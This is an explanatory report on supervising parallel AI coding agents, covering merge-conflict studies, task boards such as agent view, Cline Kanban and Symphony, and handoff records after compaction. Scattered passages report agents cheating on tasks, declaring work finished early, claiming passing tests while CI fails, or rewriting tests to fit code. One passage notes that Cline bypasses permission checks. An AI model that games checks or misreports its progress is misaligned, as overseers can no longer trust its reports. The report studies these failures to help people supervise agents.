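In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent-written pull requests, collected by early January 2026, into their target branches. Of these, 27.67% had textual conflicts. The sample left out pull requests that had already been merged, so the rate for all agent-written pull requests is probably lower. In this sample, the rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25.

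These conflicts could be with anybody's work, but Xu and colleagues tested pairs of agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time, taking one pair from each repository. They found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as two from Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. Only 122 repositories had a mixed pair, and they may differ from the rest in other ways, so mixing products may not be the cause of the higher rate. In about 42% of the conflicts Git reported, one agent had deleted a file that the other changed, or both had created the same file with different contents.

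Nobody has a good estimate of how often behavioural conflicts occur. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of changes from the history of Django, a Python web framework. Just one of 834 runs produced a failure that appeared only after merging. An earlier grading method found many more, partly because it ran both tasks' tests on the merged code but only one task's tests on each separate change. When the researchers changed functions that an agent was relying on, 97% of runs failed after merging. The Django pairs had already been through human review, which may have removed conflicts, and the researchers designed the other tasks to fail, so neither rate can be assumed to hold for unreviewed branches.

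### Two agents on connected tasks

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks. In each task, the two agents added different features to overlapping code, working in separate containers but able to message each other. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent given both features. Messages reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly raise success, because agents agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do.

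On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some drop is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that must also work. But the actual drop was steeper than if features had succeeded independently at the rate the two-agent result implies, which would have given about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

Newer models have the same trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested two kinds of connected tasks. In one, both tasks change the same code in ways that clash unless somebody designs a joint solution. In the other, the two pieces of code have to fit together. Claude Opus 4.8 produced these results:

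| How the two tasks were done | Success, same code | Success, code that must fit together | Token cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One agent gives each task to a subagent | 58% | 77% | 1.58 / 1.18 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 / 1.43 |

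Six combinations of other models and tools showed a similar pattern. In 58% of the failed parallel runs on the same code, each agent's half passed its own tests. When the two halves had to work together, the most common failure was that they merged without conflicts but used different names, function arguments or data structures.

The parallel runs represent separate developers who don't know about each other's requests. A supervisor who has both tickets can give them to one session, which was the most successful arrangement in the table. Anthropic's *parallel sessions and subagents* also recommends using one session for tasks that share files.

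Agents that work in sequence can also collide, because the second may overwrite the first's work. On tasks involving the same code, the second agent overwrote much of the first agent's work in 23% of handovers. The first requirement still worked in 37% of runs with such overwriting, compared with 73% of those without it. Showing the second agent the history of the first one's edits doubled the rate of overwriting, apparently because the agent mistook those edits for failed attempts at its own task. The developer should rerun the first task's tests after the second agent finishes.

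### Dividing work by dependency

The study of dependency-aware coordination that Long and colleagues cite is Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), *When Parallelism Pays Off*. Its system, Co-Coder, has a language model outline a project's files and which of them use one another. It then looks for the division of work that minimises

T = W + αC

where W is the time taken by the longest chain of work, C measures how strongly files given to different agents depend on each other, and α sets how much those connections count. Splitting the project more finely tends to shorten W but increases C. Co-Coder therefore gives closely connected files to the same agent, handles files that much of the project uses separately, and starts each file once the files it needs are ready.

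Yang and colleagues tested it on 28 Python projects that agents wrote from specifications, all using the small model GPT-5-mini. These are the averages for the 18 larger projects:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 min | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 min | $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent team | 16.3% | 11 min | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 min | $0.67 |

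Long and colleagues describe this as a 14% improvement in the pass rate, meaning it was 14 percentage points higher than a single agent's. About two-thirds of the tests still failed. The gains were larger in projects with more connections between files. But when nearly every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and saves no time.

Geng and Neubig's system also planned by dependency. On the Python libraries, four agents and a manager scored six percentage points higher than one agent, but took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much. The agents wrote code at the same time, but their branches had to be merged and tested one by one. Going from two agents to four raised the score, while going to eight lowered it. Planning the dependencies can improve the result, but whether it saves time also depends on how long it takes to combine the agents' work.

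### Leaving conflicts until later

A developer can also let tasks overlap and have an agent resolve the conflicts afterwards, as one of Long and colleagues' 14 interviewees did. This is sensible when the overlap is small. If two agents each add a line to the same list, their changes are compatible, and making one agent wait could take longer than fixing the merge. In Geng and Neubig's system, the agent whose branch conflicts brings in the latest main branch, resolves the conflict and submits its work again.

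The direct evidence on repairing conflicts afterwards is discouraging but weak. When Mediratta and colleagues ran agents in parallel on the same code, the combined work succeeded 14% of the time after an ordinary Git merge, and only 16% when a model also resolved conflicts. But that was a small model that Khatua and colleagues had trained for trivial conflicts. A current coding agent given both task descriptions would probably do better, since it would be working more like the second agent in a sequence, a setup that succeeded 54% of the time.

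Even a capable agent gets no conflict message about the lamp that still costs 100. If one branch deletes a file that another improves, the agent needs to know which change the developer wants. She has to check the merged code again after the agent resolves a conflict, because it may differ from both of the diffs she reviewed. Another interviewee found that reconciling the work can take more time than working in parallel saved. Repairing the overlap later is reasonable when it is only a few lines and both tasks have good tests. If two tickets change the same function, it is safer to give them to one session.

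## What should a task board show, and how does it know?

The plan for the five tickets goes out of date soon after the agents start. One agent stops to ask a question, another finishes early, and a third has printed nothing for six minutes. A task board shows each task as a card, with a column or label for its status, so the developer doesn't have to open every session to check. But the status is only as accurate as whatever updates it, which is often the agent itself.

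### From queued to merged

Seven states cover most of what happens to a task:

| State | Event that puts a task there |
|---|---|
| Queued | Somebody creates the task, or it has to wait for another one |
| Running | A person or an orchestrator starts a session for it |
| Needs input | The agent asks a question or requests permission |
| Stalled | The session produces nothing for longer than a set time, or its process dies |
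| Reported done | The agent stops and states that it has finished |
| Accepted | A person checks the work and approves it |
| Merged | Git adds the branch to the shared code |

Tasks also move backwards. A task returns from "needs input" to "running" when the agent gets an answer, and a stalled task returns to "running" after a restart. A failed CI run or a reviewer's objection sends finished work back to the agent.

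"Needs input" and "stalled" need separate labels because they call for different responses. An agent that needs input is working properly, and the developer only has to give a short answer to its question. If an agent has stalled, she first has to find out what went wrong.

Some people manage with fewer states. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026) describes running an orchestrator for each of his projects, with coloured marks in the title of every agent's thread. Green meant a pull request was ready for his decision, yellow meant the agent needed his input, and red meant it was stuck, so all three meant he had something to do. He later dropped the marks. Marks like these can be enough for one person deciding where to look next, but the marks don't record whether they have accepted the work, which matters as soon as another task or person depends on it.

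### Four sources of status

A board can get its information from the process, the agent's statement, outside evidence, or a person.

The process is the running program. The computer can report whether it is still running and when it last produced output, which is enough to detect a crash but not to tell whether the work is going well. An agent can keep a process busy for an hour by retrying the same failing command, and a process can stop because a laptop battery ran out.

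The agent's statement is anything the agent reports about its own work, including by moving a ticket to another column. It is the only source for some things, such as what the agent is trying to do or what information it needs. It is also the usual source for whether the work is finished, but it can be wrong about that.

Outside evidence comes from systems that record events independently of the agent's account. Git shows whether a branch has merged. CI shows which tests passed, but it can only run the tests that exist, and the agent may have written them. Nous Research's *Kanban*, the documentation for another agent board, describes how to tie a card to outside evidence from the start. Whoever creates the card can declare which repository or pull request its work must go through, and a link in the agent's prose doesn't count as that declaration.

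When a person accepts work, they are judging it good enough. The board can show that judgement only if the person enters it somewhere.

The four can disagree about the same card. Here is the CSV export from the earlier plan, with invented details:

```text
CSV export
  Process:   exited at 14:02
  Agent:     "Export works and all tests pass" (14:02)
  CI:        2 tests failed on commit 8f31c (14:09)
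  Person:    not reviewed
```

A board with one label per card can reflect only one of these lines. The label would be "done" if it were based on the agent's statement, "failed" if it were based on the CI result, and "stopped" if it were based on the process status. Showing all four lines takes more space, but the developer can see at once that the agent's statement and the CI result conflict.

A card should also record which commit CI tested and which commit the person accepted, because later changes can make both results out of date. If the agent fixes the two tests and pushes a new commit, the old CI result no longer applies. Similarly, when the developer with the three sessions asked for a dark theme after reviewing the frontend, any acceptance she had given covered only the version without it.

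### When "done" means two things

Many boards have three columns: to do, in progress and done. This works for a small team of people who agree to move a card to "done" only after a colleague has checked the work, but it can go wrong when agents move the cards.

One of the two data-import tickets is to retry failed imports, and the other is to add tests for the retries. The agent on the retry ticket has to decide what happens after the last retry fails. It skips the record and carries on, reports that it has finished, and moves its card to "done". The developer wanted the whole import to fail, but she is busy with the support portal.

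The test ticket was waiting for the retry ticket, so it now starts. Its agent reads the new code and writes tests that check that bad records are silently dropped. The tests pass, and the second card moves to the same column as the first. When the developer looks at the board an hour later, that column also holds work she approved that morning, and she can't tell from it which cards she has read.

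With separate columns, the retry card would have stopped at "reported done", and the tests would have waited for her. The wait is usually worth it for a dependent task, because the second task would otherwise build on any wrong decision made in the first.

### Claude Code's agent view

Anthropic released agent view in May 2026, and it was still a research preview in September. A developer opens it with the command `claude agents`. It lists background sessions from all her projects on one screen, one per row. Sessions with an open pull request appear under "Ready for review". The groups below that are "Needs input", "Working" and "Completed".

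According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, the colour or animation of the icon at the start of each row shows the session's state, such as yellow when it needs input, and the icon's shape shows whether the process is still running. Showing these separately is useful because a session can resume after its process has stopped. A background service shuts down a finished session's process after about an hour with nobody attached, but the conversation stays on disk and the session resumes when the developer replies.

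A small language model writes the row's summary when the agent's turn ends, and every few minutes during a long turn. While the agent works, the text also updates from the session's own output, at most every 15 seconds. A row that reads "menu, options, and credits done" is therefore one model's summary of what another model wrote. It helps the developer recognise the session, but it isn't evidence that the credits work.

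The color of the pull request number at the end of the row shows the outside evidence. Green means checks have passed and no review is blocking the merge, and purple means merged. Yellow means the pull request is waiting for checks or review, or its checks have failed. Any open pull request puts a session under "Ready for review", so a session can appear there with failing tests.

If she presses the space bar, a panel opens with the agent's question or result, and she can reply there without reading the whole conversation. If the agent is waiting, the panel also shows for how long. The main list shows the time since the session started, so an agent that has waited 50 minutes for an answer may have the same number beside it as one that has worked for 50 minutes. Agent view can also notify her when a session needs input, finishes or fails, but only while the screen is open.

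"Completed" is the least reliable heading. It includes sessions that finished, failed or were stopped by somebody. Their icons differ in colour, but even the green one appears before anybody has checked the work. The list also has no "accepted" state. If the task produced a pull request, its review and merge can show that the work was accepted. If the task was a research question, the list doesn't show whether she has read the answer.

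Deleting that group can lose work. She can delete the whole group at once after confirming, and agent view then removes the worktrees that Claude Code created, including any uncommitted changes. It keeps a worktree if it can't confirm that the commits there are saved elsewhere. Anthropic has the agent commit its changes before it finishes, so the sessions mainly at risk are those that failed or stopped halfway.

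Red can also be misleading. If she shuts down her computer while agents are working, their sessions show as failed if she returns within 48 hours, even though nothing was wrong with the work, and as stopped if she returns later. The list leaves out subagents and any session still open in another terminal, unless she has moved that session to the background.

### Cline Kanban

Kanban, a task board from the makers of the coding agent Cline, is a research preview that runs in a browser and works with several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. According to the blog walkthrough *cline kanban*, its columns are "Backlog", "In Progress", "Review" and "Trash".

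Cline's *Core Workflow* describes how a developer uses cards on its task board. She writes a task herself or asks an agent in a side panel to split a larger job into cards. When she starts a card, the board creates a worktree and opens a terminal there for the agent. The card then shows the agent's latest message or tool call (a command or other action the agent has requested). Clicking the card opens the agent's conversation beside a diff of everything the agent has changed. She can limit the diff to changes made during part of the conversation, and she can comment on any line to send the agent an instruction.

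The latest message or tool call is closer to what the agent did than agent view's summaries are, but it may be harder to interpret. The developer can see from a card showing a test command that the agent is testing something, but not whether this is its first attempt or its ninth. None of the four columns is specifically for an agent that needs an answer. Cline also uses experimental features to bypass permission checks, so an agent may stop less often, and the developer has fewer chances to catch a bad command before it runs.

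When she is satisfied, she can have the agent commit the work to the main branch or open a pull request. She then moves the card to the trash, which deletes the worktree and starts the next card in the chain. The trash therefore serves as a "finished" column, although it can also hold abandoned cards.

The order of these steps matters for linked cards. If she opens a pull request for the retries but throws the card away before anyone merges it, the test task starts without the retries, unless she has based that task on the retry branch.

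A chain can also run without her. Cline's *kanban* (2026), the project's introduction on GitHub, describes "auto-review" settings that automatically commit a task, open its pull request or move it to the trash. With automatic commits, the board can start the next card as soon as one is finished. That may be all the developer wants for a series of mechanical changes with good tests. For the import tickets, it would repeat the mistake of the shared "done" column, because an agent finishing one ticket would be enough to start the work that depends on it.

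### Symphony

Symphony, OpenAI's orchestrator, uses an issue tracker called Linear as its board. The specification that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published in April 2026 sets the default interval between checks at 30 seconds. On each check, Symphony does the following:

1. It looks for running agents that have gone silent, and for tickets that somebody has closed or moved.
2. It reads the tickets marked "Todo" or "In Progress".
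3. It passes over any "Todo" ticket that depends on an unfinished one.
4. It sorts the rest by priority, and then by age.
5. It starts an agent for each ticket, in a directory of its own, until it reaches the limit on agents.

If an agent produces no events for five minutes, Symphony ends the process and tries again. It waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes. Engineers therefore don't have to look for stalled terminals, but Symphony can't detect an agent that is active but doing the wrong thing. An agent that stalls at the same point every time can keep restarting as long as its ticket stays open.

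The ticket can stay "In Progress" throughout these restarts. Symphony keeps a separate record of which agents are running and which are waiting to retry, so someone who looks only at Linear may not learn that an agent has failed four times. Teams can add a status page to show this, but the specification doesn't require one.

Agents usually move the tickets, so a ticket's column shows what the agent reported. In Symphony, the column also determines whether work continues. If an agent stops while its ticket is still "In Progress", Symphony gives it another turn. If the agent moves the ticket on too early, Symphony stops working on it.

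For this reason, the specification allows a successful run to end in a column such as "Human Review". By default, a ticket there counts as neither active nor finished, so Symphony stops its agent but keeps the directory, and any ticket that depends on it has to wait. When the ticket moves to "Done", Symphony deletes the directory and lets dependent tickets start. OpenSymphony, a community version, adds columns for merging and rework.

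Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that merged pull requests rose by 500% on some teams at OpenAI in the first three weeks of using Symphony. Merging is a later stage than an agent's report that it has finished, but the figure doesn't measure how large or useful the changes were, how many contained faults, or how much time people spent on them. It also covers only some teams and has no comparison group, so it can't separate Symphony's effect from that of other changes in those three weeks.

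Suppose a team used to merge 10 pull requests a week and spent 15 minutes reviewing each, or two and a half hours in all. At 60 a week, spending 15 minutes on each would take 15 hours. We can't tell from the 500% increase alone whether the team found the extra time, the changes became easier to review, or people read less of each one.

Other teams may not get the same increase. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* points out that the system works best in code that a team has already prepared for agents, with automated tests and other safeguards. OpenAI had already prepared its own code this way.

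Once its engineers assigned whole tickets to an agent, they could no longer keep correcting it as it worked, and the result sometimes missed the point entirely. They responded by improving the tests, tools and documentation for the next attempt. They kept interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and tasks that needed experienced judgement.

### Limits on work in progress

A traditional kanban board limits how many cards a column may hold. When a column is full, people have to finish something before they start anything new. The same rule can keep agents from producing more work than their supervisor can check.

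A formula from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the size of the problem:

average number of cards waiting = cards arriving per hour × average hours each card waits

If four changes an hour arrive for review, four an hour leave, and the review column holds 12 on average, then a change waits three hours on average. Meanwhile, other branches merge, so the change drifts further from the current code, and the developer forgets more of what she asked for. If agents finish six changes an hour and she can still review only four, the column grows by two every hour and has no stable average from which to calculate the wait.

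Suppose she allows at most three cards in "reported done" and starts no new task while that column is full. If she reviews four cards an hour, each card waits about 45 minutes at most. Agents already running may push the column slightly over the limit when they finish, and some will then be idle. But idle agents are a much smaller problem for her than a pile of changes she no longer remembers.

Symphony instead limits how many agents run at once. The default is ten, and a team can set lower limits for particular columns. Both limits count only tickets with a running agent. When an agent moves its ticket to "Human Review", Symphony by default stops that agent and can start the next ticket, however many are already waiting for a person. Tickets could therefore pile up in review without breaking the limit. To avoid overloading reviewers, a team would also have to count the tickets in "Human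 Review" and hold back new ones when there are too many.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

ParallelPilot, the tool that Long and colleagues built from their interviews, adds a board to the developer's existing terminals. Its planning screen finds shared files and dependencies, as in the five-ticket example. A logger saves each session as a full record, a summary of decisions and progress, and a line or two for the card. The dashboard has columns for "Next", "Running Now" and "Done".

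The dashboard refreshes from those records every two and a half seconds. A language model checks the logs for long inactivity, errors, questions and completion messages. Any of the first three makes the card blink and show a one-line explanation and a button that opens the terminal. A completion message turns the card green, but the card moves to "Done" only after the developer confirms the result. This separates "reported done" from "accepted" more clearly than agent view and Cline Kanban do.

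Long and colleagues tested the tool in August 2026 with 16 developers from their company. All had tried parallel sessions, but 15 called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each developer worked both with and without the tool, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. They varied which condition came first and which project went with it.

The two projects were a dating app and a shopping app. Each had six tickets, including two that changed the same file, two where one depended on the other, and one that needed a product decision. Participants had 20 minutes per project. Without ParallelPilot, they used GitHub Copilot and could open several sessions, create worktrees and keep notes.

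| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | Yes |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
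| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Trust in the output | 4.50 | 4.69 | No |

The last five rows are ratings from 1 to 7. The rate of completed tickets rose by 63%. Fourteen people finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it, and 14 preferred it to their current setup.

This is the best evidence so far that a tool of this kind helps people run several agents, but it doesn't isolate the dashboard's effect, because participants with ParallelPilot also got a planning assistant and a five-minute video about supervising agents. The people whose ratings for planning and coordination improved most tended to show the largest gains in completed tickets. Improvements in monitoring were correlated with feeling more efficient, but not significantly with measured output. These correlations are tentative, since there were only 16 people, but they suggest that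 the extra tickets may have come more from the plan than from the dashboard.

The unchanged ratings for control fit what the tool does. A blinking card shows a developer that an agent has a question about failed imports, but she still needs to know the import code to answer it. Some participants felt they understood less with the tool. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of it, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in control, though the study did find a large gain in noticing.

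The experiment also left out a large part of the job, since nobody had to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers checked that each completed ticket matched a change in the code, which is a much lower standard than checking that the change was correct. Twenty minutes is also short enough for people to remember most of what they asked for.

Reviewing the code would probably shrink the percentage of time saved. People who finished all six tickets in both conditions took 15.87 minutes without the tool and 12.43 with it, a saving of 22%. If they had then spent five minutes reading each change, the totals would have been about 46 and 42 minutes, a saving of 7.5%. The peak of 3.25 agents also applies to developers who were not reading the code, and the number of agents one developer can supervise falls quickly once they do.

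A team that adopts such a board should expect to catch more unanswered questions, but should still set aside the same amount of time for review. Long and colleagues recommend making the code and evidence behind each status quick to reach, with the level of detail depending on the task. For a syntax fix, a small diff and a passing CI run on the card may be enough. For a database schema change, the board could require the developer to open the diff before marking the card "accepted".

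## How is unfinished work handed to another session or person?

A task can stay marked "in progress" for days while several sessions work on it in turn. Whenever a session stops before the work is finished, somebody has to hand it over. Often a session stops because the conversation has nearly filled the agent's context window. The software that runs the agent then replaces the conversation with a summary, and the agent continues from there. A session can also crash, a colleague can take over the task, or the developer can return on Monday to work she left on Friday.

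A handoff usually preserves the files but loses much of the conversation. For example, a new agent can find a half-built retry loop in the code but can't tell from it that the developer ruled out skipping bad records or that an earlier approach timed out.

### What a summary leaves out

Compaction replaces a conversation with a shorter version. Most coding agents start it when the context window is 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They took 44 real coding sessions, had a language model list the instructions users had given before a compaction, and checked which ones were still in the next summary. The summaries had lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build (such as "add a CSV export"), 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone (such as "don't touch the billing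 code").

An agent can often work out what it is building from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't show what the developer has forbidden. Losses also build up, because the agent writes each summary from the previous one. In another of Salle and colleagues' tests, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary lacked about one rule, the tenth about two and the thirtieth nearly all, although the prompt had asked the agent to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The dropped rules didn't explain the cheating, since the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

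The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same regardless of how early compaction started. A developer who looks only at test results would therefore see no sign that the agent had lost her instructions, so she would have no reason to repeat them. A rule that matters for the whole project should go in a file that every session reads at the start.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents finish a task from a summary. It used 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, and stopped each one partway. One of 12 models then cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent continued with only as many steps as the original run had left. Agents finished 56.7% of all tasks and about 74% of the coding tasks. The test is strict because an agent that needs one extra step fails. When coding tasks were stopped three-quarters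 of the way through, agents finished 71.9% of them with the files and no history, and 86.1% when they also had a summary.

When a summary left out something critical, the agent was more likely to repeat finished work. Some summaries presented guesses as established facts. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems settled, and that an agent has little reason to look for missing information if it doesn't know the information is missing. Gemini CLI was the only coding agent compared in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) that checked its own summaries, which it did by asking the model whether the summary had left out anything critical.

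### A good handoff record and a poor one

A handoff record is a file or ticket that tells the next session or person the state of unfinished work. Suppose the session on the retry ticket ends halfway. With invented details, its record could look like this:

```text
Goal:       Retry each failed record up to 3 times. If the last retry
            fails, the whole import fails and saves nothing.
            Don't change the log format: a billing script reads it.
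Done when:  All import tests pass, plus a new one in which every
            retry fails and the database stays as it was.
Code:       Branch import-retries, commit 4c19e, plus uncommitted
            edits to importer.py in ../import-retries.
Changed:    importer.py now retries. Undoing a failed import: not started.
Checks:     pytest tests/test_import.py on 4c19e: 11 passed, 1 failed
            (test_bad_record: import should fail but doesn't).
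            Not rerun since the uncommitted edits.
Tried:      One database transaction for the whole import.
            Timed out on the 50,000-record sample.
Undecided:  Wait between retries: fixed or increasing? Ask developer.
Next:       Import into a temporary table, copy it over at the end.
```

A handoff should state the goal and how to tell when the work is done. The goal should keep the developer's own wording, including anything she has forbidden, because summaries often leave out prohibitions. The test for "done" is easiest to agree on before anyone writes code. In Anthropic's system for building whole applications, one agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and another agent reviewed the proposal. One agreement, for a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

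The branch and commit identify the version of the code that the rest of the record describes. A new worktree won't contain uncommitted edits, so it is safer to commit them before the handoff, even if they're unfinished.

**Changed.** The diff already shows what the agent wrote. The useful part of this line is what the agent hasn't started.

For each check already run, the next agent needs the exact command, the commit it ran on and the result, because "tests pass" could refer to any tests on any version of the code.

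A failed attempt is worth recording along with the reason it failed. For example, if a single transaction failed on large imports and the developer later decides that imports will never exceed 1,000 records, the next agent can see that a single transaction might work.

A handoff note should list each open question with the name of the person who has to answer it. The next step in the note is only a suggestion, and the new agent may find a better one.

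A program can use Git and the command log to fill in several of these lines, such as the changed files and the last test result, but the agent still has to supply the reasons.

Here is a poor record of the same work:

```text
Added retry logic to the importer. Most tests pass.
Still to do: error handling and cleanup.
```

All of this is true, but the next agent is likely to get several things wrong. It may take "error handling" to mean logging a bad record and moving on, which the developer didn't want. It may treat the failing test as an old problem, or rewrite the test to match the code. If it starts from the branch in a new worktree, it will assume it has all the code. If it works out that a failed import must save nothing, it will probably try the obvious solution, a single transaction, and run into the same timeout. It will also choose how long to wait between retries without telling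 the developer there was a choice.

### How much a record saves

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 real bug-fixing tasks and had another agent take over. The second agent always got the same files and task description. It got either nothing else, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fields much like those above. The table gives the median number of events, meaning actions and their outputs, and the share of tasks solved for three models that took over:

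| What the next agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Any kind of history saved a lot of work. Its effect on success was smaller, and for the two kinds of notes it was statistically significant only with Devstral. The models tested were small open ones, so a stronger agent might work out more from the files alone, or make better use of the notes.

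At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the code was already correct and the next agent only had to leave it that way. Devstral left it correct 77.0% of the time when given only the files, and at least 93.4% of the time when also given any history. An agent that doesn't know a task is finished may therefore break working code.

Structured notes did no better than free-form summaries overall. In one task, only the structured notes led to a fix. They listed the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial solution. In another, they left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the next agent failed, although agents given the full log or the free-form summary succeeded. The main argument for fixed fields is that a person can spot an empty "Checks" line more easily than a missing sentence in a paragraph.

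The full log helped most, but it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as notes did. Some agents also spent effort separating dead ends from useful evidence, and a session of several hours could produce a log too long for the next agent to read.

### Progress files, tickets and stored sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a method for handing over work through files. The first session turns a short request into a list of features and starts a progress file. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, each with steps for testing it and a "passes" value set to false. Every later session makes some progress, updates the files and leaves the code in a state another developer could build on.

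The method addresses two problems that occurred without it. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent would see that much of the application existed and declare the job done. A list with 90 features still marked as failing makes that mistake harder to make, though the agent itself changes the marks.

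Anthropic also used to clear the context between sessions and start the next agent from a written handoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed this because it tended to wrap up early when its context seemed to be running out. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't, so Anthropic stopped clearing the context and let a single session run with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the need for these resets as an example of an assumption that became outdated as models improved. Better models may need fewer written handoffs within one run, but a colleague who takes over the ticket still needs one.

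When several agents work in parallel, each task should have its own progress file, because the branches will conflict at the merge if they all edit the same one. If nobody commits the file, it disappears when the task board deletes the worktree.

A ticket comment avoids both problems, and a colleague can read it without downloading the code. But comments pile up, and a new agent may follow a plan that a later comment replaced. A single comment that each session updates is easier to use than a long thread, and it should identify the commit it describes.

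Stored session logs keep everything, including things nobody thought to write down, so they are useful as a backup but a poor way to introduce the work to a new session or person. Salle and colleagues saved the whole conversation to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. Scores were no better than with a summary alone, and one model did worse.

### Tracing code to the session that wrote it

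Some handovers happen long after the work is finished, such as when a developer finds a strange line six months later and wants to know why it's there. `git blame` shows the commit that last changed the line and who made that commit. If an agent wrote the line, the name shown is often a developer's, and that developer may never have read it.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard for recording where lines of code came from. Each record ties a range of lines in a file to the conversation that produced it, and can include whether a human, an AI or both wrote the lines, and which model was used. In the specification's example, an agent wrote lines 42 to 67 of `parser.ts`. To look up line 50, a tool runs `git blame` to find the commit, opens the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line, along with a link to the conversation. A hash of the text (a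 short code calculated from it) helps tools follow the lines if they move.

Cognition's draft *Agent Trace* (2026) leaves open where to store its records and what to do when somebody rewrites the Git history. It lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google Jules among its supporters, but in April Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, reported only early interest from teams.

A tool from Entire, a company founded by former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, saves a "checkpoint" whenever the developer or agent commits. The checkpoint contains the prompts, the agent's replies, the files touched and a record of which lines the agent wrote. Checkpoints go on a separate branch so they don't clutter the project's history. The commit message includes the checkpoint's ID, which keeps the commit and checkpoint linked when a developer combines or reorders commits (Scarlett, 2026, *The Entire CLI*).

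The same data can help people continue unfinished work. According to Entire, the command `entire session resume` switches to a branch, restores its latest saved sessions and prints the commands to continue them, including sessions that a coworker started. An experimental command, `entire why`, traces a line of code to the prompt that produced it. A test by TechStackups found that the tool captured the agent's reasoning well, but that returning to an earlier state was less straightforward than the documentation suggested.

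Saving conversations also creates a privacy risk. In a public repository, anybody can read the checkpoints unless the team stores them elsewhere. Entire tries to remove passwords and keys from the checkpoints but doesn't guarantee that it will find them all.

Conversation transcripts are more useful for investigating old code than for taking over a task that somebody left this morning. A transcript can show that the developer asked for three retries, but it may not show whether three is still the right number. Reading an hour-long transcript to find the one open question is also tedious.

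### Switch-SWE

Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, tested whether an agent can return to its own unfinished work. They built 200 coding tasks from the histories of 19 Python projects and divided each task into several requests. In the uninterrupted version, an agent received the requests one after another. In the interleaved version, it switched between that task and four other unfinished tasks from the same project. Each task had its own copy of the code, but all five shared one conversation. A typical interleaved session had 22 requests, and the agent returned to the main task three times.

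All seven agents solved fewer of the main tasks when other work came between:

| Model and coding agent | Uninterrupted | Interleaved | Loss (points) | Tokens, relative to uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.3, OpenCode | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3, KimiCode | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 | 1.4 |
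| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini CLI | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The average loss was 11.5 percentage points. The last column shows only the tokens that agents used on the main task after returning to it, compared with those used in a whole uninterrupted session. Most agents called the model about as often as before, so the extra tokens probably came from rereading the conversation about the other tasks.

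The average loss was smaller when the other tasks changed files in the same folders as the main one (8.1 points) than when they didn't (14.9 points). The two groups contained different main tasks, so the folders may not be the reason.

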